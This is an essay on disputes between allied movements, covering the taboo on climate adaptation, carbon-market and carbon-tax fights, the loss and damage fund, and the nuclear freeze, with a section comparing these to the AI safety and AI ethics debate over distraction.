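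The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, agreed in 1992, aimed mainly to stabilise greenhouse gases. It uses "adaptation" and its variants only six times, according to *Adaptation and Indigenous peoples in the United Nations Framework Convention* (Ford, Maillet, Pouliot et al., 2016). Lisa Schipper, a social scientist who attended many of the early negotiations, reviewed the research on them in *Climate Change Adaptation and Development* (2007). She found that scholars broadly agreed that the negotiators had given adaptation no significant place, but not on whether this was a mistake. According to the IPCC (2007), adaptation became a policy focus only with the Marrakech Accords of 2001.

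The French economist Damian (2007), in *Il faut réévaluer la place de l’adaptation dans la politique climatique*, gave five reasons why adaptation was neglected. Talk of adaptation implied that the effort to cut emissions would fail, which supporters of that effort found unthinkable. It also invited poor countries to ask for compensation from the countries that had emitted most. The other three reasons were more practical. Nobody could define adaptation precisely or estimate its cost, whereas mitigation had a clear target and ready tools such as taxes and tradable permits. Scientists were still unsure how much warming was inevitable, and the treaty covered only human-caused climate change, not the droughts and storms that societies had always faced. Fear of defeatism was therefore only part of the explanation, and some governments had a financial reason to encourage that fear.

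The treaty's narrow definition had strange results. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on emission cuts, rich countries could choose to help pay the costs that greenhouse gases added to poor countries' existing problems. In the Philippines, the sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while heavy groundwater pumping was sinking the land by several centimetres to more than ten centimetres a year. A fund that paid only for the effects of emissions would cover a small part of the flood risk there.

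### Who wanted adaptation

The Philippine example comes from *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins, Rayner and Sarewitz, 2007), a commentary in *Nature* and the best-known attack on the taboo. All four accepted that people were warming the planet, and Pielke thought the case for changing energy policy was overwhelmingly strong. They likened campaigners' distaste for adaptation to the religious right's distaste for sex education, a comparison Rayner had helped to publish in 1998. In both cases, the objectors believed that teaching people to cope with the consequences of a behaviour would encourage it.

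These adaptation researchers were established academics, but their field had little standing. Lara Hansen, who worked on adaptation for the World Wildlife Fund in the early 2000s, told Ostrander that she and her colleagues used to joke that all the world's experts on it "could fit in an elevator". Most emissions researchers were physicists, chemists or oceanographers, while adaptation drew on geography, urban planning and emergency management. The division therefore followed profession and, to some extent, status. It was also hostile enough that Burton was called an enemy.

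The demographic divide was between rich and poor countries. Leaders of poor countries, especially island nations, were already asking for help with adaptation while diplomats drafted the 1992 treaty. Schipper told Ostrander that rich countries avoided the subject because they feared appearing responsible for the damage, and she summed up their attitude as "Oh, shut that door." Poor countries did get a promise of help with the costs, and in the 2002 Delhi Declaration they secured a statement that adaptation was a high priority for all countries. Their later campaign for payments for *loss and damage*, meaning harm that neither mitigation nor adaptation prevents, is part of the wider dispute over climate justice.

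Some people did use adaptation as an argument against cutting emissions. In 2001 the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg wrote that radical cuts would cost far more than adapting to higher temperatures, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument. Schipper quipped that those who thought adaptation alone would be enough were usually "super-privileged white men". Supporters of the taboo were right that adaptation could serve as an excuse, but by avoiding the subject they failed the Bangladeshis and Maldivians who needed help most. The fossil fuel lobby mostly avoided the subject too, since discussing adaptation meant admitting that the planet was warming.

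### The moral hazard argument

The case for the taboo can be set out in five steps:

1. Cutting emissions is costly, and governments will do it only if they and their voters fear the consequences of doing nothing.
2. Preparing for warming makes those consequences seem less frightening, or gives politicians an excuse to wait.
3. So the more support adaptation receives, the less governments will do to cut emissions.
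4. Adaptation cannot make up for the lost cuts, because some damage is too great to adapt to.
5. Campaigners should therefore avoid promoting adaptation, at least until governments have committed themselves to deep cuts.

In his early work in the late 1950s, Burton learned that levees, the banks that hold back rivers, sometimes attracted more building on the land behind them, so a flood large enough to overtop them did more damage than it might have before. This shows that people take more risks when they feel protected, which supports the second step, but it does not show that people who live behind a levee care less about carbon dioxide.

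In the comments on his blog post *LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008), Pielke argued with a reader, Darrel, over whether adaptation undercuts mitigation. Pielke wrote that saying it does was like saying that healthy eating undercuts research on heart surgery. Darrel answered that Pielke had the comparison backwards. In Darrel's version, cutting emissions is the lifestyle change that prevents the disease, adaptation is the surgery, and people may be less willing to change their habits if they expect surgery to repair the damage. His analogy fits the climate better, but his conclusion is still a guess about how voters think.

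The economist Olivier Godard, whom Damian quotes, thought that adaptation could speed up environmental damage even if everybody behaved rationally. His reasoning was presumably that sea walls reduce the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, so a government that weighs costs against benefits will choose to cut fewer tonnes. The strength of this effect depends on who gets the walls, however, since better flood defences in Bangladesh hardly change what American voters stand to lose from warming.

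Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith (2010), in *Adaptation to Global Warming*, made the strongest case for putting mitigation first. They said the world needed both mitigation and adaptation, but that money and attention are limited, so people easily read a call for more adaptation as a call for less mitigation. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported that Pielke thought adapting to warming was cheaper and more effective than fighting it. Pielke said this misrepresented him, but two years later the reporter still stood by the story.

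They argued mainly that planners do not know what to adapt to, although claims that adaptation is cheaper than cutting emissions assume they do. Farmers and cities adapt to local conditions rather than to the planet's average temperature, and climate models predicted local conditions badly. For much of North America, including most of the Midwest, fewer than two-thirds of 21 models agreed on whether summers would become wetter or drier. Southern California might need expensive plants to recycle waste water in a drier future, or reservoirs and flood control in a wetter one, and would struggle to pay for both. The models also could not simulate extreme outcomes such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet, which might raise sea levels by 5 or 6 metres. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of such disasters even if nobody can say how likely they are.

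This is a good argument against relying on adaptation instead of mitigation, but a weak one against helping people adapt to dangers they already face. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, no one needed a forecast for 2100 to know that New Orleans needed better levees. Oreskes and colleagues agreed that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on defences and evacuation plans might have averted tens of billions in hurricane damage.

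The argument also leaves out the harm done by waiting. Someone who accepts the first four steps must still show that deeper emissions cuts would save more lives than would be lost for lack of protection. Many of the people at risk had emitted very little and had no say in the strategy. Daniel Sarewitz, one of the four *Nature* authors, said in ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming* that failing to adapt would "consign millions to death and disruption".

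Hansen thinks the third step gets the effect backwards. She calls adaptation "the gateway drug to mitigation", because people who plan for floods in their own town see how much easier it would be to stop emitting. In 2006 she showed a couple of hundred people at a workshop in Florida a simulation of a hurricane with the sea two metres higher. It left little of the Florida Keys above water except some highway bridges and a cemetery. They asked to see it three times. Hansen later heard that people in the region had become much more interested in cutting emissions. But the organisers had also screened Gore's climate documentary that evening, so it is impossible to tell what changed their minds.

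### What weakened the taboo

Past emissions had made some warming certain, and by the early 2000s governments were clearly not cutting emissions fast enough to prevent more. The Bush administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and *Coming full circle* (Roberts and Huq, 2015) describes how negotiators turned to adaptation soon afterwards. In Marrakech that year, they set up three funds that could pay for adaptation in developing countries. Damage was also becoming more visible. Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, said in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that adaptation had been "politically incorrect", but that after two decades of frequent hurricanes, droughts and floods people were adapting anyway.

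Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons in 2007 why the taboo could not last. Emission cuts would take decades to affect the climate, poor countries were demanding protection, and people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on coasts. They cited an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 even without climate change, and that warming would add at most 7%. The emission cuts that some campaigners justified by pointing to malaria would therefore address only a small part of the risk.

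In 2008, Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but now thought that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) welcomed the news but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments counted it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. At a conference in Cancún in 2010, governments agreed for the first time to give adaptation "the same priority as mitigation".

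According to Damian, George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, put adaptation first in his climate proposals of May 2007. This gave defenders of the taboo some reason to feel vindicated. But Bush had turned against the protocol six years earlier, while the taboo was still strong, so interest in adaptation is unlikely to have caused his decision. Governments also kept negotiating over emissions after the taboo ended, and reached the Paris Agreement in 2015. They might have made deeper cuts if adaptation had stayed off the agenda, but there is little sign of the collapse in support that campaigners had feared.

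Adaptation has gained far more status than money. The UN Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* put public finance from abroad for adaptation in developing countries at $26 billion in 2023, down from $28 billion the year before. It estimated that these countries would need $310–365 billion a year by 2035, or 12 to 14 times as much. Developing countries themselves and private investors would cover part of that, but the gap is still large. Scientific American similarly complains that vulnerable communities are not getting money from those who contributed most to climate change.

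The gap supports an objection that Jonathan Gilligan, a scientist who had moved into climate policy, put to Pielke in 2008. He asked why a world that lacked the will to cut emissions would spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars helping the poorest countries adapt. The taboo among researchers and campaigners gave way to evidence, as the disagreement reading would predict. The division between rich and poor countries has lasted, which fits the exclusion reading, because the rich countries changed their official position without giving up much money. Some environmentalists still object to adaptation. An opinion article in Undark (2025) described it as an illusion and called for "degrowth", a planned reduction in production and consumption.

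### Testing for a trade-off

Jan Urban, Davina Vačkářová and Tomas Badura later tested whether adaptation and mitigation compete for public support, and found in a study of four countries that they do not (*Climate adaptation and climate mitigation do not undermine each other*, 2021). Like the experiment on cage-free eggs, such research can show how the public responds. It is weaker evidence of how ministers will divide a budget, because they may have to choose between a sea wall and a wind farm even if voters want both.

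Critics of AI safety make a similar charge, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

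The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in every case. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms. But participants saw the headlines only briefly and could worry about both dangers at once, whereas a legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or funders.

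Erich Grunewald, whose study Häggström cites, looked for a trade-off outside the laboratory. He used Google data from January 2022 to estimate how other searches changed when interest in extinction risk rose. For most topics he found no clear effect. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, interest rose by 0.4 standard deviations for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and fell by 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search, and some look odd. For example, interest in extinction risk apparently reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

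Grunewald also found that critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, when extinction warnings were in the news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly rate from $114,000 to about $443,000. The evidence for Gebru's institute, DAIR, is more mixed. Its Ford funding rose, but Grunewald lists no renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant it received from the MacArthur Foundation in 2021.

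All these figures end in 2023, and foundations can take many months to change what they fund. Interest in AI was also growing fast, so AI ethics could have gained money and followers while missing out on a larger share. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer to AI safety, admits that each piece of evidence is weak. However, Silva's later count of conference papers supports the same conclusion. The ethics share held steady while the safety share grew, so any papers that safety research displaced were mostly not about AI ethics.

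Government attention is harder to judge. Grunewald notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. Campaigners for climate adaptation had often heard a similar argument, that their problem was a local one.

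Concern about present harms may even help AI safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI. Warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. The team includes people from advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Still, their result resembles Hansen's experience in Florida.

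### Which AI camp resembles adaptation?

AI ethics resembles climate adaptation because both deal with harm that is already happening, and AI safety resembles mitigation because both try to prevent something worse. But the roles in the two disputes are reversed, since advocates of mitigation told advocates of adaptation to be quiet, while in AI, by Häggström's account, most such calls come from AI ethics.

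The analogy between climate adaptation and AI ethics is also weak in substance. Adaptation researchers help people live with warming, whereas AI ethics researchers usually want companies to fix or stop selling products such as biased hiring software and face recognition, which is closer to cutting emissions. Adaptation researchers also agreed with their opponents about the science, while many people in AI ethics think the danger of losing control of AI is negligible. Grunewald similarly observes that hardly any environmentalists care only about the present effects of climate change, but a large group in AI cares only about present harms. He concludes that the dispute over distraction is really about how large the risks are. If so, even perfect evidence that the two causes do not compete would not resolve the disagreement.

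A climate campaigner's 2026 essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, draws the comparison differently. It compares mitigation to the governance of AI development and to technical alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It compares adaptation to preparing society to absorb the shocks. The campaigner worries that AI safety is treating such preparation as second best, as the climate movement did with adaptation, and calls the supposed choice between preventing harm and preparing for it "clearly a mistake".

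The essay quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), who call this preparation *societal adaptation*. They argue that controlling which systems companies build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore want societies to reduce the damage that advanced AI does once it has spread, for example through better defences against cyberattacks. On this view, the rift between mitigation and adaptation is within AI safety, and the comparison leaves out much of AI ethics.

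Societal adaptation to AI could also create a moral hazard. A company that wants to release a risky model could cite stronger cyber defences as a reason to go ahead, much as levees encouraged building on the land behind them. Some outcomes may also be impossible to adapt to. The climatologist Stephen Schneider said in 2008 that "you can't adapt to melting the Greenland ice sheet", and people who fear extinction from AI would say the same of a system that had escaped human control.

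How much the climate precedent favours adaptation to AI depends partly on how many organisations can build dangerous systems. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, but according to the campaigner's essay, only a handful of leading AI laboratories and a dozen or two states matter, "at least for now". Prevention may therefore be easier for AI than it was for the climate. GovAI's researchers expect that advantage to shrink. Once a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, which makes the model rather like carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere.

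## Climate justice movements and large climate organisations

Rich countries dropped their objections to climate adaptation but paid little for it. Climate justice campaigners regard the missing money as a debt. They argue that the countries and companies that caused most of the warming should pay the people it harms, and that those people should help decide how to spend the money. Since 2007 the campaigners have clashed with large climate organisations over both points, beginning with an argument about carbon markets.

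### Two networks at the UN talks

The Climate Action Network (CAN), founded in 1989, coordinates environmental organisations that lobby at the UN climate talks, including WWF and Greenpeace. In the 2000s it pressed rich countries to accept deep, binding cuts in emissions. Many of its members also accepted carbon markets, in which a company or government that exceeds its emissions limit buys permits from one that emits less than its limit. Some markets let the buyer use *offsets* instead, which are credits for cuts made outside the market, for example by protecting a forest. In 2003 WWF helped set up the Gold Standard, a quality label for offsets.

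Supporters of carbon trading say it makes emissions cuts cheaper, so governments will agree to deeper ones. Opponents answer that rich emitters keep polluting while offset projects take over land where people in poor countries live.

In December 2007, opponents of carbon trading formed their own network, Climate Justice Now!, at the UN climate talks in Bali. Its members included the peasant farmers' movement La Vía Campesina, the Freedom from Debt Coalition in the Philippines and Friends of the Earth International, according to World Rainforest Movement's *Coalition created to intensify actions to prevent and respond to climate change*. In its founding statement, Climate Justice Now! (2007) called offsets, forest carbon trading and fuels made from crops "false solutions". The network wanted people to consume less, leave fossil fuels in the ground and respect Indigenous land rights. It also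 wanted "huge financial transfers from North to South", based on historical responsibility and funded from military budgets, new taxes and debt cancellation.

The statement blames governments, financial institutions and multinational companies, and does not mention CAN. But the two networks could hardly lobby for the same text, because some members of one were certifying offsets that the other wanted to abolish. They also differed over what counted as success. Indonesia's environment minister, who chaired the Bali conference, called the outcome a breakthrough. Petermann reported in *Climate Change Negotiations* that many Indigenous and social movements saw it as a step backward, because governments had abandoned firm targets and strengthened carbon trading.

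The two sides disagreed about means, and they divided partly along demographic lines, since many of the new network's members came from poor countries. Friends of the Earth International was an exception, an old and well-known federation that sided with the challengers because of its politics.

At the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, CAN's members joined a large publicity campaign for a "fair, ambitious and binding" treaty. Climate Justice Now! and a direct-action network called Climate Justice Action doubted that the talks could produce one. On 16 December their supporters tried to push through the police lines around the conference centre and hold a "people's assembly", and some accredited delegates walked out to join them. Police used batons to stop both groups. The UN barred Friends of the Earth's delegates that day and then cut the number of observers to a few hundred, which shut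 out many of the lobbyists who had chosen to work inside the talks.

The leaders of a few powerful countries then wrote the Copenhagen Accord, which set no binding limits. Neither network got what it wanted, and a united front probably would not have changed the outcome, since the main obstacle was disagreement between the United States and China. The UN came to divide the speaking time of environmental organisations between the two networks, which gave the challengers official recognition without requiring either side to change its mind. Climate Justice Now! faded, and its website seems to have been inactive since 2012, according to CovCAN's *Climate Justice Now*.

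### Washington State's carbon tax

The same quarrel over money and control reached voters in 2016, when Washington State voted on Initiative 732 (I-732). The economist Yoram Bauman founded the group behind it, Carbon Washington, which gathered more than 350,000 signatures, according to Fortune (2016). The measure would have taxed carbon dioxide from fossil fuels at $25 a ton and returned the money through tax cuts. Carbon Washington said the state would lower its sales tax by one percentage point, cut a tax on manufacturers and pay up to $1,500 a year to each of 460,000 low-income households.

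Bauman hoped that a tax that did not enlarge the government would win over conservatives, and some Republican legislators supported it. Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group, also campaigned for it. According to Planetizen's *Why Don't Environmentalists Support Washington's Carbon Tax Measure?*, the Sierra Club withheld its support and the state Democratic Party opposed the measure. One of the Club's complaints was that a tax prices emissions but does not cap them.

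The main disagreement was over how to use the revenue. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental groups, unions and communities of color, had been preparing its own carbon measure when I-732 qualified for the ballot. republicEn, a conservative group that favours carbon taxes, reported that the Alliance's plan would have spent 75% of the money on clean energy and 25% on disadvantaged communities. Under I-732, about 75% would have gone to the sales tax cut and the payments to low-income households.

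Poor households would have gained something from either plan. I-732 offered them cash, while the Alliance wanted buses, jobs and cleaner air in their neighbourhoods, which households could not buy for themselves. There was also a practical objection to replacing other taxes with a carbon tax. If the tax works, emissions and revenue both fall, leaving less money for schools and hospitals. State officials estimated that I-732 would cost the budget hundreds of millions of dollars over its first six years, though its sponsors disputed the figure.

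Environmental justice groups also objected that Carbon Washington had not included communities of color in drafting the measure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington state's carbon tax initiative was defeated*. The Alliance said it had sought a compromise but that Carbon Washington would not give up the tax swap, Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax* reported. Front and Centered, a coalition of 60 community and social justice groups that included the NAACP, opposed the measure. The Alliance took no formal position, according to a correction to The Christian Science Monitor's *One state tests liberals' ability to rally around a carbon tax*.

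I-732 lost by 1,571,080 votes to 1,091,626 in the 13 November count given in Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum*, and only King County, which includes Seattle, voted in favour. Reversing the result would have required about 240,000 people, or 15% of those who voted no, to vote yes instead. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club might have persuaded some of these voters, but probably not all of them.

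The Alliance put forward its own measure, Initiative 1631 (I-1631), in 2018. This time unions, tribes, communities of color and large organisations such as the Nature Conservancy worked on it together. It would have required the state to spend at least 35% of the money in ways that benefited the areas most harmed by pollution, and a public board would have overseen the spending.

| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
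|---|---|---|
| Charge per ton of carbon dioxide | $25 | $15 from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation |
| Use of the money | Tax cuts and payments to low-income households | 70% clean air and energy, 25% water and forests, 5% affected communities |
| Main supporters | Carbon Washington, Audubon Washington, some Republican legislators | Unions, tribes, communities of color, most large environmental groups |
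| Votes in favour | 41% | 43% |

Including the challengers in the I-1631 coalition ended most of the fighting among environmentalists but won only about two percentage points more support than I-732 had. The campaign against I-1631, heavily funded by oil companies, raised more than $30 million, about twice as much as its supporters, while I-732 had faced much less organised spending. But I-1631 also charged less per ton and went before voters in a good year for Democrats, which should have helped it. A united coalition was probably not enough to pass a carbon charge in Washington, but the two votes cannot show how much unity helped.

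In 2021 the state legislature passed a carbon market instead, the Climate Commitment Act, which also reserved money for the communities that suffer most from pollution. Front and Centered opposed it because companies could still buy the right to pollute. In 2024 about 62% of voters voted against repealing the law. It shared the money as the challengers had asked, but included the trading that one of their main organisations opposed.

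### California's carbon market

California's dispute shows why some groups reject a carbon market even if they receive part of its revenue. The market limits the state's total emissions, but an individual refinery can buy permits and keep polluting as before. Its carbon dioxide does little harm to people living nearby, but the soot and toxic gases from the same chimneys do harm them. Friends of the Earth had the same objection to a federal climate bill. Its retired president, Brent Blackwelder, told High Country News that the bill would perpetuate "toxic hot spots" and let polluters "buy indulgences" in the form of offsets.

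Environmental justice groups sued California's air regulator in 2009, and a judge ruled in 2011 that it had not properly considered alternatives to emissions trading. The regulator revised its analysis and opened the market anyway. A 2012 law then directed a quarter of the proceeds to projects that benefit disadvantaged communities. When the legislature extended the market in 2017, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council supported the extension, while the California Environmental Justice Alliance and the Sierra Club's California branch opposed it. The Sierra Club was one of the large organisations that had received the angry letters of 1990.

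If the groups had objected only to being excluded from the money, the 2012 law should have reduced their opposition more than it did. They still lacked control over the rules, so they could object both to trading and to who had chosen it.

### From Vanuatu's proposal to a fund

An older dispute concerns payments for loss and damage, meaning harm that adaptation cannot prevent, such as the disappearance of an island. In 1991, while diplomats were drafting the UN climate convention, Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed an international insurance pool. Industrialised countries would have had to pay into it according to their national income and carbon dioxide emissions, and it would have compensated low-lying countries for losses from sea-level rise. Governments left the pool out of the convention.

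For the next two decades, loss and damage was mainly a demand of island states and other poor countries. Large climate organisations concentrated on emissions, partly for the reasons that had made adaptation suspect. They took up the demand around 2012, when WWF joined the development charities ActionAid and CARE in calling for an international system to deal with loss and damage. The Copenhagen summit had made it harder to believe that emission cuts would come in time to prevent serious harm. Development charities also had staff and partners in the affected countries, and probably brought the demand into the wider climate movement.

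The change became public at the Warsaw conference of November 2013, which opened three days after Typhoon Haiyan devastated parts of the Philippines. Several hundred campaigners, including delegates from WWF, Greenpeace, Oxfam and Friends of the Earth, walked out together over the lack of progress. At the conference, governments agreed to create the Warsaw International Mechanism, which gathers knowledge and coordinates work on loss and damage but does not pay for the losses themselves.

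The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave loss and damage its own article. The United States feared open-ended legal claims, so governments stated in the accompanying decision that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Several island states declared that they had not given up their rights under international law. Vanuatu later led a campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which advised in July 2025 that states may owe reparations if they break their climate obligations.

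In 2022, at Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, governments finally agreed to set up a climate disaster fund. Developing countries hold a majority of the seats on its board, and the World Bank hosts its secretariat and manages its money. The agreement met the demand for a fund but avoided the demand for compensation. AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) that calls for "climate reparations" from the main historical emitters "ultimately did not materialize".

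### Pledges, payments and Nepal

By October 2026 rich countries had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund, according to AFP, but it had paid out nothing. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports World Bank figures for 7 July, which show $474 million available to spend, $128 million that donors had signed for but not delivered, and $197 million in pledges without signed agreements.

The board set aside $250 million for a trial phase, with grants of $5 million to $20 million. Countries submitted 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. In July the board added $92 million, bringing the total to about an eighth of what applicants had requested. It also considered the first four projects, worth just over $80 million, and approved none. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) called the decision disappointing but understandable, because those four were considered first only because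 they had applied early, and a fund that could afford about 20 projects had reason to choose more carefully.

On 26 August an avalanche of ice and rock sent floods through valleys in Nepal, killing more than 1,400 people and leaving over 5,000 missing. Nepal's ministers wrote to the fund five days later, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. The board did not hold an emergency meeting until 22 October, when it set aside $20 million for Nepal, the most a country can request in one application. The grant would cover about 0.4% of the government's $4.78 billion estimate for reconstruction, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal and wait for the board to approve it.

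The amount was small, but the board had never before reserved money for a particular country, and the two sides immediately argued over what the decision meant. The EU's representative, Jan Dusik, said it was not a precedent but could provide lessons for the fund's long-term design. Pakistan's Ali Tauqeer Sheikh told him not to "define the boundaries for learning".

The argument continued at the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November 2026. Developing countries wanted to instruct the fund to prepare rapid payments after disasters, so that the next disaster would not require an emergency board meeting. The EU, Canada, Britain and New Zealand wanted to give the board no guidance. New Zealand's reason was that the board had not yet approved its first projects. The adopted text encourages the board to learn from its response to Nepal but does not mention rapid payments,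 according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*. Negotiators also dropped a line on the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

Hong writes for Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that supports developing countries in the talks. *COP31* (2026), from the specialist news site Carbon Brief, similarly describes the results on support for disaster-hit countries as limited or procedural. The two organisations differ more over why the conference failed to agree on its main political statement, the "Antalya pact". In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), also from Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text referred to a transition away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief reports that several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the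 pact too. Countries that agree they are owed money can still disagree about how much to concede on emissions to get it.

### Who pays and who decides

The rift between the campaigning organisations has narrowed considerably. In October 2026, Fill The Fund's press release *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) quoted both CAN's director, Tasneem Essop, and the climate justice campaigner Harjeet Singh. Singh said that Nepal needed billions and the fund was responding in millions. Essop said that developed countries "cannot treat their obligations as a matter of goodwill", which is close to what Climate Justice Now! had demanded in 2007. At the fund's July board meeting, a speaker from the Demand Climate Justice campaign represented environmental organisations as a whole.

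The reconciliation on this issue has lasted for more than a decade. It came after the large organisations changed their demands, which fits the disagreement reading. Having a common opponent in the governments that refuse to pay also helped, as the costly quarrel reading would predict. The agreement is narrower than the press releases suggest, because the groups can campaign for a fund without settling the older argument about carbon trading.

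But governments granted the demand in a much reduced form. Vanuatu's 1991 plan would have made contributions compulsory and set them by a formula, while payments into today's fund are voluntary. In July, developed countries opposed even the word "urging" in a decision about new contributions, although the final text kept it. They also rejected a fundraising event for 2026. Singh thinks they want to keep the fund small.

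Developing countries' majority on the board has not given them control of the money. Donors decide how much to contribute, and Hong (2026) reported in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* that a dispute with the World Bank delayed a scheme to help countries prepare their requests. The majority also does not satisfy everyone the fund is meant to help. The trial phase concentrates on national programmes, while activists had asked for community projects, according to e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase*. At the July meeting, Kalea Aquino, speaking for Indigenous organisations, asked for a date by which they could apply directly.

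Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, director of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, told Pacific leaders in Antalya that the fund had to go "from being ridiculous to being relevant" (PINA, *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action*, 2026). Schalatek (2026) warned in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* that it could remain a "largely empty shell". The fund's first formal round of new contributions will start in 2027 at the earliest, and the board's co-chairs have warned that the money could run out by the end of that year.

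## Arms-control experts and anti-nuclear activists

Climate justice campaigners wanted money and control over how to spend it, while anti-nuclear activists have mostly wanted access to decisions about nuclear weapons. A small circle of officials and specialists decides how many of these weapons a country needs, and many of them have thought the public too ill-informed to take part. Outsiders tend to see specialists and activists as one cause because both fear nuclear war, but the two groups have disagreed for decades about what to demand.

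*Disarmament* means getting rid of nuclear weapons. *Arms control* means managing them by treaty, for example by limiting their number, banning certain types and letting each side check that the other is complying. Someone can support arms control and still want to keep some weapons because they believe the threat of retaliation prevents attack.

Arms control doesn't always lead to disarmament. In 1963, after mothers protested about radioactive fallout in milk, a treaty ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere. David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, points out that the number of tests then rose, because the treaty still allowed them underground. In the late 1960s, some campaigners against missile defences wanted to end the arms race, while others wanted to preserve each side's ability to destroy the other. The 1972 treaty restricting those defences achieved what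 the second group wanted but gave the first group very little.

### Forsberg and the freeze

Randall Forsberg, the founder of the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, was both an arms-control expert and an activist. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she recalled taking a temporary job as a typist at a new peace research institute in Stockholm in 1968. The reports she typed convinced her that governments were not seriously trying to reduce their weapons. She decided to learn as much as people in government knew, but to stay out of government and turn her expertise "outward instead of inward" by teaching activists and journalists.

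In 1979 President Carter asked the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range weapons. Forsberg thought it was weak because it set ceilings but let both sides build their next generation of missiles. Even this treaty met strong resistance, and Carter withdrew it in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Forsberg concluded that arms-control supporters in Washington needed a mass movement behind them.

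Forsberg had described how to build one a month earlier, in a ten-minute speech to about 600 activists. Peace groups were asking for everything from the cancellation of a single missile to total disarmament, which confused the public. She wanted them to unite behind one moderate demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, several of the groups were already campaigning for an American moratorium. Her main change was to apply the demand to the Soviets too, which answered the charge that peace activists wanted only their own country to disarm.

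The campaign spread from the bottom up. In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" and asked readers to take it to their town councils, school boards and garden clubs. That November the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up, won 33 of those towns, and 30 of the 33 also backed the freeze, according to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. In June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and later that year voters in nine of ten states approved freeze referendums. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

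### Why specialists doubted it

Most of the arms-control community was sceptical of a freeze. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control* records that many specialists thought an agreement would take years at best, which would disappoint a movement that depended on the hope of quick results. Their estimate was reasonable, since SALT II had taken about seven years to negotiate and mainly required each side to count missiles, submarines and bombers. Checking that a rival had stopped making warheads would presumably have been harder, because satellites cannot see inside a factory.

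Forsberg recalled that traditional arms-control experts thought the freeze unworkable and also undesirable, because they wanted the United States to keep modernising its weapons. If she was right, a faster way to verify a freeze would not have won them over.

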